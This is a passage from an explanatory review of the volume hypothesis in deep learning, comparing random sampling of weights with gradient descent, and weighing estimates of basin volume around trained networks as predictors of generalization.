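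Nobody knows whether neural network training favors error correction. *Simple versus Short* suggests looking at backup heads, parts of a transformer that take over when researchers disable another part. Murfet expects this self-repair to lower λ, because it makes the network's behavior less sensitive to small changes in the weights, but calls this an untested intuition. Murfet does not think λ usefully approximates program length in neural networks, and guesses that their inductive biases are "much more interesting and complex" than a preference for short descriptions.

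## Random sampling compared with gradient descent

Both explanations treat a trained network as roughly a random draw from the weights that fit the training data. The most direct test is to make such draws and compare them with trained networks. If coarse volume explains generalization, the two should predict new examples about equally well. In most experiments on images, the randomly drawn weights predict much better than chance but worse than trained weights. In some very small networks, they predict better than trained weights.

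### Versions of the volume hypothesis

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) proposed the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. The hypothesis is that good solutions take up more of weight space than bad ones. They offered it as an alternative to the common view that gradient descent itself steers networks towards good solutions. Later papers use the same name for several different claims.

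Pakman and colleagues use "volume hypothesis" for a claim about weight space alone, that among weights with zero training error, those with low test error fill a large volume. Scherlis and Belrose use it for a claim about training. They propose that, apart from the loss, the volumes of different regions mostly determine which networks gradient descent produces. The strongest form of this claim is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, which they think is probably false for real networks. They find a weaker form more realistic, in which the chance of ending up in a low-loss region is proportional to the share of the initialization distribution in the neighborhood that contains it. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) apply the term to the volumes of minima with low training loss, and ask how these change with the amount of data.

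Most of the volume of weights that fit the training data can generalize far better than chance even if gradient descent does not sample weights in proportion to volume. Suppose that on a task with two classes, random weights that fit the data get 80% of new examples right and trained weights get 95%. The random weights do far better than chance, but if gradient descent sampled in proportion to volume, the trained weights would also get about 80%.

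Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume can be a basic explanation. Whether a setting of the weights generalizes well depends on the test data, so they consider the claim that good solutions have large volume either tautological or ill-defined. They prefer to start from simplicity bias, which can be defined from the prior over functions without test data, and to treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence.

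### SGD as an approximate Bayesian sampler

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard et al., 2021), which Skalse relies on, compares two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S. P_B(f|S) is the probability that a random network computes f, given that the network fits S. P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that SGD, started from random weights, ends at f.

Mingard and colleagues made functions countable by identifying each one with its answers on 100 test images. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to tell even from odd digits using 10,000 images from MNIST. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label the 100 test images, and only about 167,000 of them contain three or fewer mistakes. The researchers trained the network a million times and also drew a million samples from an approximation to the Bayesian posterior.

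SGD misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and the Bayesian samples misclassified 1.61%. Both methods produced 913 of the same labelings, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. For most of these labelings, the two probabilities were within a factor of ten of each other. The results were similar, though the agreement was often weaker, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for an LSTM on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the parameter-function map is the main source of inductive bias and that the choice of optimizer has only second-order effects.

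Sampling random networks until one fit 10,000 images would have taken too long, so Mingard and colleagues drew their Bayesian samples from a Gaussian process instead, which matches random networks exactly only when their layers are infinitely wide. They mention that Wenzel and colleagues had found larger differences between SGD and Bayesian predictions when sampling networks of finite width.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a fit. For their main comparison, Mingard and colleagues labeled the images −1 or 1 and required the outputs to be close to those values, whereas guess and check only requires each output to have the right sign. For example, suppose that under the prior, a very wide network's outputs on two images each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The second output is positive with probability 1/2 + arcsin(0.9)/π, or 86%, if we know only that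 the first is positive, but with probability 98% if we know that the first is exactly 1.

The prior is the same in both cases, but the stricter condition cuts the error from 14% to 2%. The close match on MNIST therefore supports the claim that SGD resembles sampling from networks that fit the labels with a margin. When a fit required only correct labels, Mingard and colleagues needed a further approximation, and they calculated probabilities only for functions the optimizer had already found. The agreement was looser in this case, possibly because of the approximation.

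### Guess and check

Chiang and colleagues avoided the infinite-width approximation by sampling ordinary networks. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept a network only if it classified every training example correctly. They used LeNet, an early convolutional design with more than 10,000 weights, to distinguish two classes of images from MNIST or CIFAR-10.

The training sets had between 2 and 32 images, because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of images. A coin-tossing classifier gets all 32 binary labels right about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Fitting the training images doesn't guarantee good accuracy on new ones, since Chiang and colleagues found weights that fitted the training images but misclassified 10,000 test images. The networks they found by guessing, however, did much better than linear models, with accuracy they described as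 comparable to that of SGD.

But they compared only networks with similar training losses. Since scaling up a ReLU network's weights can shrink its loss without changing its classifications, they first divided out the size of the weights in each layer. They sorted the networks into bins by this normalized loss and compared guessing with SGD inside each bin. In slides on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang acknowledges that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

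This is a serious qualification. If gradient descent reaches a low normalized loss more often than guessing does, and networks with lower normalized loss predict better, comparing networks only within bins removes part of what gradient descent contributes. Chiang and colleagues found that accuracy rose as the normalized loss fell, even among networks that already fitted every training image.

On larger training sets, other gradient-free methods generalized about as well as SGD. One was Pattern Search, which changes one weight at a time and keeps improvements. According to the slides, this result does not directly support the volume hypothesis, since a local search does not sample randomly from the weights that fit. But it suggests that good generalization doesn't require gradients.

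### A better initialization for SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the experiment in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and traced the apparent tie between the two methods to a poor choice of starting weights. They used each method to produce 2,000 networks that fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
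| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

The scale of the weights has no effect on guessing, for the reason just given, but it strongly affects SGD. If a layer has 400 inputs and its weights are uniform between −1 and 1, the layer makes a typical signal about eight times larger, so a few such layers produce very large outputs. The slope of the usual loss with respect to the output is 1/(1 + e^a), where a is the amount by which the output favors the right class. At a = 1 the slope is 0.27, but at a = 20 it is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Training therefore practically stops once a network with large weights gets every training image right. Kaiming initialization, the standard method, scales the starting weights to the size of each layer. This keeps the outputs moderate, so the network continues to improve after its first perfect fit.

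Most of this improvement is a larger margin, roughly the distance from the training images to the boundary between the two classes. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guessing that already fitted all 16 images. SGD improved nearly all of them, and the final networks looked no different from those trained in the usual way. Peleg and Hein infer that the functions SGD prefers occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

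Peleg and Hein raise another objection to the loss bins. Chiang and colleagues divided the output by the Frobenius norm of each layer, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This norm can grow with width even when the layer does not stretch its inputs more. For example, an identity matrix leaves every input unchanged, but its norm is 10 with 100 neurons and 20 with 400. Equal normalized losses are therefore not comparable between narrow and wide networks. Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how fast the output can change as the input changes. Chiang and colleagues had found that guessed networks within a fixed bin improved with width, but with the new measure these networks got worse as width increased.

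Averaging over all the networks that fit the data avoids this problem. Peleg and Hein did this for LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet. As width increased, networks trained by SGD generalized better, but the accuracy of guessed networks and the share of random weights that fitted the data stayed about the same. So the benefit of width came from SGD and cannot be explained by coarse volume. Greater depth made guessed networks less accurate, and made SGD-trained networks either less accurate or no better. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, but only for training sets this small.

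### Measuring volumes too small to hit by guessing

Guessing becomes impractical for larger training sets, because a classifier that picks among ten digits at random labels 30 images correctly once in 10³⁰ attempts. Physicists face the same problem when they count the arrangements of a material that have a very unusual energy. In 2001 Fugao Wang and David Landau devised a random walk that visits rare arrangements more often than guessing does. Pakman and colleagues applied this method to networks whose weights are all either −1 or 1, so that volume is a count of weight settings. They estimated g(A, Q), the number of settings that get A training images right and have test accuracy Q.

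1. Start from some setting of the weights, and assume that g is the same for every combination of A and Q.
2. Propose flipping a few weights, and calculate the new values A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). A move to a combination that currently seems a million times rarer always succeeds. A move to one that seems a million times more common succeeds once in a million tries.
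4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current combination by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718. This makes the walk less likely to stay there or return.
5. When the walk has spent about the same time at every combination, replace f with its square root. Repeat until f is almost exactly 1.

The walk visits each combination in proportion to its true count divided by the estimate of g. If the walk spends equal time at every combination, the estimates must be proportional to the true counts. Among settings that get every training image right, the accuracy Q with the largest count is the one random sampling would most likely produce.

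### Small networks where random weights do better

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, had already used the Wang–Landau method on a small task with continuous weights. Entropy in the title means the logarithm of volume. The networks had to distinguish two interlocking spirals, given 20 points from each. They had three or four hidden layers of six or eight neurons, for a total of 116 to 258 weights.

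For eight combinations of network size and training time, Zhang compared trained networks with the average over all weights that had the same training loss. Trained networks got 71% to 78% of the test points right, while the average over weights was 83% to 87%. That average was at least nine percentage points higher every time, a difference in the opposite direction to Peleg and Hein's result. Zhang likens trained networks to a physical system that has not reached equilibrium.

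In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended this work to networks with up to a million weights and to several tasks, including image recognition and language modeling. They treated the weights as the positions of atoms and the training loss as their potential energy. They then ran a molecular simulation, which used the slope of the loss to move through weight space more efficiently than random steps would. They used it to estimate the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test performance, and compared typical weights with trained ones at the same training loss.

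In most of Yang and colleagues' tests, typical weights did at least as well as those from SGD. A network with 362 weights that learned from 250 MNIST images reached about 76% accuracy with random sampling and 68% with SGD. They call this the high-entropy advantage. It was larger in narrow networks, and in one of their examples it had faded by a width of 1,000 neurons.

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, several of the same researchers report an even larger advantage in networks that show grokking. They suggest that gradient descent lowers the loss too quickly and traps these networks in solutions that fit the training data but do not generalize, just as rapid cooling can trap a liquid in a disordered, glassy state. They removed the delay in generalization with a toy optimizer based on the Wang–Landau method.

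These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of gradient descent. Yang et al. and Zhang both restricted the random weights to a bounded region, which excludes functions that need very large weights. Zhang does not report imposing the same limit on the trained networks, so the limit could have given random sampling an advantage unrelated to volume.

### Binary networks with up to 600 images

Pakman and colleagues thought the results might conflict because the studies used different amounts of training data. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training images, while Yang and colleagues had generally used more. If random sampling catches up with gradient descent as the training set grows, both results could be right. Pakman and colleagues tested this with 30, 300 and 600 images, using all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

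Their base model had one convolutional layer, two further layers and 75,958 binary weights. The deeper model had an extra convolutional layer, and the wider one had twice as many neurons in a hidden layer, for a total of 151,862 weights. The largest calculation took 645 hours. For comparison, they trained the same architectures by gradient descent (GD), keeping a continuous version of each weight for the gradient step and using only its sign in the network. The table gives test accuracy for random sampling and for GD on the full training set.

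| Images | Model | MNIST, random | MNIST, GD | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5% | 55.2% | 32.4% | 53.6% |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9% | 59.5% | 33.4% | 61.2% |
| 300 | Base | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5% | 78.8% | 61.5% | 72.8% |
| 300 | Wider | 68.7% | 84.1% | 62.0% | 77.5% |
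| 600 | Base | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9% | 85.5% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1% | 89.0% | 68.1% | 79.6% |

For the base model on MNIST, the gap falls from 30.2 points at 30 images to 13.5 at 600. Every gap shrinks between 30 and 300 images, for both full-batch gradient descent and SGD. The range of accuracies among random weights that fit also narrows. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias becomes more important as data accumulate.

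### Does the amount of data settle the conflict?

The evidence for convergence is weaker than the shrinking gaps suggest. Between 300 and 600 images, four of the twelve gaps grow, including that of the deeper model on MNIST, where gradient descent's lead rises from 8.3 to 12.6 points. A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink anyway as both methods approach 100% accuracy. The ratio of error rates instead grows for the base model on MNIST, where random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent at 30 images, 2.0 times as many at 300 and 2.2 times as many at 600. This ratio is also higher at 600 images than at 30 for the other two models on MNIST, but it falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

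Random sampling with 600 training images is less accurate than gradient descent with 300 in all six combinations of model and data set. At this scale, switching from random sampling to gradient descent therefore improves accuracy more than doubling the training set does.

The number of examples also doesn't explain why random sampling does better than gradient descent in some studies and worse in others. Yang and colleagues found random sampling about eight points ahead on MNIST with 250 images, while Pakman and colleagues found it 8 to 17 points behind full-batch gradient descent with 300. Zhang's random networks were ahead with only 40 examples, while Peleg and Hein's were behind with a similar number, 32.

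Network size is a more promising explanation. The small MNIST network of Yang and colleagues had about 1.4 weights per training image, while Pakman's base model had about 250 when there were 300 training images. Gradient descent may easily get stuck in poor solutions in a network as small as Yang's, and the high-entropy advantage faded in wider networks. Peleg and Hein found that SGD benefits from width while guessing does not, which would produce the same pattern. If network size is the explanation, random sampling has its advantage in networks quite unlike the heavily overparameterized ones that the volume hypothesis was meant to explain.

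The studies also differ in what they count as fitting the data. Peleg and Hein, and Pakman and colleagues, accept any weights that classify the training images correctly, even if only by a small margin. Yang and colleagues, and Zhang, compare networks at equal training loss. When the weights are bounded, a very low loss requires a large margin on most examples. In the calculation with two images, a similar change of criterion cut the error from 14% to 2%. The difference in criteria could therefore explain much of the disagreement between the studies' results, but none of these experiments varies the criterion while holding the architecture, data and limits on the weights fixed.

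### Two theorems about matrix factorization

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) prove results about guess and check in a simplified model of a network. The task is to reconstruct an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements, such as some of its entries. The learner is a deep linear network, which represents its answer as a product of weight matrices. The paper also considers versions with nonlinear functions between the layers. The network's width is the size of the inner matrices, and its depth is the number of matrices.

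They prove that at fixed depth, the performance of guess and check falls to chance as the width goes to infinity. In that limit, weights that fit the measurements predict the rest of the matrix no better than weights drawn without looking at the data. They assume the weights are random, independent and centered on zero, and scaled so that the entries of the product keep a typical size of about 1.

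To see why, take a product of two matrices with width k. Each entry is a sum of k random terms, so it approaches a Gaussian distribution as k grows. Different entries are uncorrelated, and uncorrelated jointly Gaussian quantities are independent, so in this limit the measured entries carry no information about the others. Suppose the true matrix is 2 by 2 with every entry equal to 1, and the learner sees three of them. With k = 1, the product always has rank one, so the three known entries force the fourth to be 1. For large k, the fourth entry averages only about 1/k over the random weights that fit, with a spread of about 1 on either side.

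Gradient descent can do much better on the same problem. Earlier theorems show that, starting from small weights, it can recover low-rank matrices from few measurements, even with wide factors. Alexander and colleagues describe their example as the first canonical case in which guess and check is provably worse than gradient descent.

Depth has the opposite effect. With the width fixed, guess and check becomes perfect as the depth goes to infinity. Each random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and over many layers these differences multiply until one direction dominates and the product is almost exactly rank one. For 2-by-2 matrices with independent standard Gaussian entries, each extra layer typically halves the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger, so after 20 layers the ratio is about one in a million, and three known entries again determine the fourth.

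This works only if the true matrix also has rank one and the measurements are enough to identify a rank-one matrix. For example, if the true matrix is the 2-by-2 identity and the observed entries are 1, 0 and 0, a rank-one product has 0 as its last entry instead of 1. Getting close to the limit can also take many layers. For 100-by-100 Gaussian matrices, it takes about 450 layers to reduce the ratio of the second singular value to the first by a factor of ten.

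The theorem about width probably doesn't apply to image networks. In matrix completion, a wide random network treats different entries as unrelated. For images, even an infinitely wide network gives correlated outputs for similar inputs, so the training labels remain informative. This is how the Gaussian process in the experiment by Mingard and colleagues could misclassify only 1.61% of test images, even though it represents an infinitely wide network.

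Experiments on the effects of width and depth show no consistent pattern.

| Study | Effect of width on random sampling | Effect of depth on random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues (theorems) | Worse | Better |
| Zhang | Worse | Better |
| Peleg and Hein | Little change | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Slightly better in five of six cases | Mixed |

Zhang's results agree with the theorems, but Peleg and Hein's conflict with them on depth. Extra layers can shift the prior towards simpler functions, as the drift towards rank one does, but this helps only if the target is simple in the same way. No rule about width or depth seems likely to hold across tasks.

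### Consequences for models of training as sampling

Skalse's alternative combines two claims from the Oxford account, and these experiments support one better than the other. The parameter-function map does have a strong bias that helps with real images. On 16 images of two digits, guessing achieved 71% of SGD's improvement over chance. On the base model with MNIST, random sampling achieved 38% of gradient descent's improvement with 30 images and 83% with 600. The claim that SGD is like a random draw from the weights that fit the training data is harder to defend in these settings, because guessing made nearly five times as many errors as properly initialized SGD on the 16 images.

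The contrast with the 2021 result is partly a matter of scale. Mingard and colleagues found that the Bayesian probabilities of functions that fit the data can vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, so agreement to within a factor of ten is impressive on that scale. But a tenfold difference in probability can still change the error rate by a large factor. "First order" and "second order" in their conclusion refer to the logarithm of probability, so a second-order effect can still decide whether a network is useful.

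The consequences for SLT are less direct, because guess and check does not sample from the posterior in Watanabe's theory. That posterior weights each setting by the probability it gives to the labels. A network that gives each of 16 correct labels a probability just over 1/2 has about 1/65,000 of the weight of one that gives each a probability near 1, whereas guess and check counts the two equally. If the prior allows only moderate outputs, the posterior therefore gives more weight to networks with larger margins, which SGD also produces with standard starting weights. If the prior allows enormous outputs, nearly every network that fits the labels gives them probabilities near 1, so the posterior is close to the distribution that guess and check samples.

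Guess and check also doesn't test the learning coefficient, because it counts only thresholded answers, for which the exponent in the volume law is zero, as in the Oxford group's Boolean experiments. Yang and colleagues' comparisons at equal training loss are closer to Watanabe's setting. They suggest that SGD can fail to match the results that typical low-loss weights would give, at least in small networks, so the assumption that gradient descent ends up where the posterior does remains doubtful for SLT as well.

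The weaker hypothesis of Scherlis and Belrose can accommodate some of this. They point out that ordinary optimizers do not reproduce the Bayesian posterior inside a basin that is steeper in some directions than in others, so they require training to be fair only between basins. When Peleg and Hein ran SGD starting from guessed networks, the networks improved and kept their fit to the training data. If those networks stayed in the same basins, volume could still have determined which basin each run reached, while gradient descent found a better point inside it. But Peleg and Hein did not check whether the networks changed basins, so their experiment does not distinguish this possibility from a preference for basins with little volume.

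## Measured volumes around trained networks

To find out whether gradient descent favors basins with large volume, researchers have to measure the basins it reaches. Random sampling doesn't work for a large network, because no realistic number of draws would land near a given set of trained weights. Scherlis and Belrose instead measure outwards from the trained network. In their experiments and later ones, networks trained to overfit had less volume around them than ordinary networks. But among ordinary networks, volume has not reliably predicted generalization.

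### Measuring outwards from one network

Scherlis and Belrose define a network's neighborhood as all the weight settings one can reach from it in a straight line before its predictions change too much. They measure the change by the average KL divergence on a sample of inputs, usually with a cutoff of 0.01 nats. Mathematicians call such a region a star domain. Scherlis and Belrose estimate its volume in four steps.

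1. Choose a random direction in weight space.
2. Move the weights in that direction and search for the distance r at which the KL divergence reaches the cutoff.
3. Integrate the density of the initialization distribution along the line from zero to r. Multiply the density at distance t by t^(d−1), because a cone around the line widens with distance.
4. Repeat for many directions, average the results, and multiply by the surface area of a unit sphere in d dimensions.

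With a constant density, step 3 would give r^d/d. W. Ronny Huang and colleagues used this simpler version in 2020, but it often gives an infinite volume. For example, in one set of handwritten digits, some pixels were never used in the validation images, so the weights attached to them could take any value without changing the predictions. Using the initialization distribution as the density keeps every volume finite, because the volume is then the probability that a random draw from that distribution lands in the neighborhood.

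### Why the plain estimate is far too small

The plain estimate is right on average, but almost every run underestimates the volume by an enormous factor. Suppose the loss is quadratic, a₁w₁² + … + a_d w_d². In a random direction, the distance to the cutoff ε is close to √(ε/ā), where ā is the arithmetic mean of the curvatures aᵢ. But the true volume depends on their geometric mean, which is smaller whenever the curvatures differ, so a typical run gives too small a volume.

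If half the curvatures are 1 and half are 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.505 and the geometric mean is 0.1. A typical sampled direction gives a distance of 1.41√ε, but a ball with the correct volume has a radius of 3.16√ε. With a million weights, this error makes the estimated volume too small by about 350,000 orders of magnitude. The missing volume lies in rare directions that barely change the weights with curvature 1, and taking a few thousand more samples will not find them.

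Scherlis and Belrose use preconditioning to sample flatter directions more often. They stretch each random direction along the flatter axes, then correct for the uneven sampling. If the neighborhood is an ellipsoid and the stretching matches its shape, every sample gives the exact volume. For real networks, they base the stretching on the running average of each weight's squared gradient, which the Adam optimizer already keeps. This average tends to be larger for steeper weights.

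Scherlis and Belrose can compare preconditioners without knowing the true volume. Their estimates are never negative and are right on average, so the chance of overshooting by m orders of magnitude is at most 10^(−m). A larger estimate is therefore almost certainly a better one. On a network with 4,810 weights, the Adam record did about as well as the exact curvature of each weight taken separately. Surprisingly, the full matrix of curvatures, which also describes how the weights interact, gave little improvement over no preconditioning. Scherlis and Belrose do not know how close even their best estimates are to the truth.

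### One in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸)

Pythia 31M is a language model with about 31 million weights. The estimated chance that randomly drawn weights would land in the neighborhood of this trained model, and so make nearly the same predictions on 20 samples of text, is one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), which is a 1 followed by 360 million zeros.

The figure leaves out models of similar quality that make somewhat different predictions, so it is not the chance that random weights will give an equally good language model. Nor is it the chance that training will succeed. The figure also leaves out equivalent copies of the network with the neurons in a different order, but these add little. A network with six layers of 1,000 neurons has about 10^15,400 such copies, which would change an exponent of 360 million by 0.004%.

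The figure overstates the model's information content. It amounts to about 39 bits per weight, but a computer can store each weight in 32 bits or fewer. One likely reason is that the estimator tends to underestimate the volume. Another is that weights can grow during training until they are very improbable under the initialization distribution. A weight five standard deviations from zero adds 18 bits more to the figure than a weight at zero, even if its exact value hardly matters.

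### Networks trained to overfit

Scherlis and Belrose expected networks that generalize badly to have smaller neighborhoods than networks that generalize well, provided both fit the training data. They tested this on a version of the convolutional network ConvNeXt with 3.4 million weights. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and "poisoned" another by adding a term to the loss that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still reached a low training loss but generalized worse.

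At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, with or without preconditioning. This was true both on 1,024 held-out images and on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike. The measurement could therefore detect the overfitting without any of the images on which the poisoned network failed.

For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's only at around 30,000 steps, when its losses on the held-out images and the poison images began to diverge strongly. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the poison term had slowed learning at first. Pythia's volume also fell throughout training, steeply at first and then roughly exponentially. Volume tends to shrink as a network learns anything, so a larger volume is a sign of better generalization only when comparing networks that fit the training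 data about equally well.

Poisoning is also an unusual way to produce bad generalization. The poisoned network had to learn both the ordinary task and how to fail on particular images, so it should need more information and occupy less volume. The comparison helps to explain why ordinary training doesn't produce such networks, but it doesn't show that, among the networks ordinary training does produce, those with more volume generalize better.

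Nor does a volume measurement by itself test whether volume determines where training ends up. Scherlis and Belrose write the odds of ending in region A instead of region B as

P(A)/P(B) = [volume of A / volume of B] × [mean density in A / mean density in B]

Density here means how much more probable training has made a weight setting than it was at initialization. If training sampled from the Bayesian posterior, the ratio of densities between regions with the same training loss would be 1. A weaker version of the volume hypothesis requires only that the ratio of volumes matter more than the ratio of densities. The ConvNeXt experiment measured volumes but not densities. Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring the probability of a training outcome more directly by estimating the volume of the starting weights that lead to it.

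### EleutherAI's negative results

Later in 2025, EleutherAI tried to use local volume to predict how different architectures learn and reported mostly negative results in *Studying inductive biases of random networks via local volumes*. Teney and colleagues had found that random networks with activations such as tanh compute more complex functions when they have more layers or larger weights. If local volume reflects simplicity, it should fall as the number of layers or the size of the weights increases.

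The researchers varied the number of additional layers from one to five and the scale of the weights from about 0.3 to 3.2. They used five activation functions (ReLU, GELU, tanh, sigmoid and Gaussian) and measured 100 random networks for each setup, at several cutoffs. Neither larger weights nor more layers led to the expected drop in volume. Teney and colleagues' results would lead us to expect little change for ReLU, but a clear one for tanh and Gaussian activations.

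The researchers then measured the volumes of networks as they trained on modular addition. Training generally lowered the volume, as in the earlier experiments, but the volumes didn't predict which networks would learn the task. ReLU and GELU networks had similar volumes, yet more of the GELU networks grokked. EleutherAI concluded that no single number is likely to capture a network's inductive bias.

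These results are evidence against local volume as a measure of simplicity, but they don't show that the prior over functions is unbiased. A simple function could have a high total probability because it occupies many neighborhoods of ordinary size, which measuring one neighborhood at a time would miss.

In another 2025 post, EleutherAI reported that local volume also did badly at detecting unusual inputs. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, treating inputs with small volumes as suspicious scored 0.38, while a method based on the network's internal activations scored 0.76. Local volume was also mediocre at picking out models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. EleutherAI said it had no current plans to continue this research.

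### More data, smaller minima

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko asked how volume changes with the amount of training data. They trained networks on between 0.1% and 100% of a data set, then measured the volume around each one using only the loss on a small part of the data. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so training on those 60 images could in principle have found it.

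They defined a basin by training loss, usually below 0.1, and used the older estimator with 500 random directions. They scaled each direction to the size of the weights in each layer, so that rescaling a layer would affect the estimate less.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on little data had the largest basins and the worst test accuracy. Networks trained on more data generalized far better but had smaller basins, even when measured on the small data set. These results contradict the old idea that flatter minima generalize better, at least across networks trained on different amounts of data. But they fit the volume hypothesis as a claim about training, since gradient descent on the small data set found the larger basins and missed the smaller, better ones. They also fit the Oxford account, in which extra data helps by ruling out wrong functions with large volume.

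For the image tasks, the basin that training found shrank as the data set grew. The largest distance to the edge of the basin, r, followed a power law, r ∝ D^α, where D is the number of training examples. The table gives the results for four networks, including the factor by which r shrinks when D grows a thousandfold.

| Network and data | α | Shrinkage of r | Test accuracy, 0.1% of data | Test accuracy, all data |
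|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | −0.18 | 3.6 | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | −0.09 | 1.8 | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | −0.34 | 10 | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | −0.23 | 5.0 | 23.0% | 75.5% |

The fully connected MNIST network has about 235,000 weights, so a 3.6-fold decrease in r reduces the volume by roughly 129,000 orders of magnitude. Basins shrank more slowly in the convolutional networks, which also generalized better. Fan and colleagues speculate that when an architecture suits the data, even a small sample gives a loss landscape close to the true one.

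With the training data held fixed, the relation often reversed, and larger basins went with higher accuracy. Small batches produced both, as did sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights surrounded by low loss. Among networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the relation was noisy and varied with the task and the amount of data. Poisoned networks had smaller basins, as in the ConvNeXt experiment. Adding wrongly labeled examples equal to about 3% of the training set was enough to make a visible difference.

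Scherlis and Belrose suggested that adaptive optimizers such as Adam might generalize worse than SGD because they partly cancel the advantage of functions with large volume. On MNIST, however, Fan and colleagues found that SGD generally reached smaller basins than AdamW, a variant of Adam, and still had slightly higher accuracy (97.9% against 97.7%). This is weak evidence against the suggestion because the two papers measure volume in different ways.

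### Many small minima

Modular arithmetic and a task with points arranged in a spiral (a "swiss roll") did not follow the pattern. On both, networks trained on a moderately large data set sometimes had smaller basins than networks trained on more data. In those cases, gradient descent therefore did not find larger basins that also fitted the smaller data set and generalized better.

Fan and colleagues reply that the volume hypothesis concerns total volume. Enough small basins with similar test accuracy can together have more volume than one large basin, in which case training will usually end in one of the small ones. As partial support, they note that the basins on these tasks differed in volume by about as much as basins reached from different random starts.

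This could be right, but it would take a great many basins. The swiss-roll network had five hidden layers of 32 neurons, with roughly 4,400 weights. If one basin is 10% narrower than another in every direction, it would take about 10²⁰⁰ of the narrower basins to match the wider one's volume. Counting the copies of each basin produced by reordering neurons doesn't make up for this difference, because both kinds of basin have similar numbers of copies. The number of distinct solutions might also grow exponentially with the number of weights, but Fan and colleagues didn't count them.

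Grokking shows the difference between local and total volume especially clearly. When Fan and colleagues extended training on modular arithmetic from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed, test accuracy rose sharply, and the volume around the network fell steadily, so the generalizing solution was in a narrower valley than the memorizing one. Yet researchers who estimate total volume describe grokking as a move towards the kind of solution that occupies the most volume overall. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) presents it as slow relaxation to a state of maximum entropy, where entropy is the logarithm of total volume. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) reports that the high-entropy advantage that Yang and colleagues found is particularly large in grokking, and treats entropy as a complement to local measures of flatness.

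Both descriptions can be true if generalizing solutions are narrow but very numerous. But they come from separate experiments, and neither group both counted basins and measured their sizes in the same network.

Total and local volume can also respond differently to new data. Adding a training example can never increase the total volume of weights that classify every example correctly, but it can increase the volume of a basin defined by average loss. Fan and colleagues produced such a case by adding MNIST images in unequal proportions to the data for a network that had trained on the same imbalance. Pakman and colleagues found that test accuracies among perfect fits become more concentrated with more data, which they consider consistent with the shrinking basins. But their result concerns the relative volumes of good and bad solutions, and it doesn't show how large any one basin is.

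### Shape, cutoff and bias

A star domain can leave out most of a connected region. Fan and colleagues describe a model that depends only on the product of two weights, w₁w₂, where any product between 1 − s and 1 + s is good enough. The acceptable settings form a curved strip of infinite area. With s = 0.2, straight lines that start at w₁ = w₂ = 1 and stay inside the strip reach an area of only about 0.68. This area stays the same if the starting point is changed by multiplying one weight by a constant and dividing the other by it, so the measure doesn't depend on this arbitrary choice of scale. But nobody has shown that this holds in larger networks.

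Tightening the loss cutoff from 0.1 to 0.01 changed the MNIST exponent from −0.18 to −0.26, and omitting the adjustment for layer size changed the exponent to −0.09. The MNIST basins stayed in the same order, but for the swiss roll, a different cutoff could reverse which of two basins looked larger.

An estimator that always falls short can still rank networks incorrectly, because the shortfall depends on how unequal the curvatures are. A bowl whose curvatures are all 0.505 would give the same plain estimate as the earlier bowl with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, although at a million weights the true volume of the 0.505 bowl is 350,000 orders of magnitude smaller. The plain estimates that Fan and colleagues use are therefore close to a measure of average curvature. Preconditioning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Because preconditioning could also favor one network over another, Scherlis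 and Belrose report the plain estimates as well.

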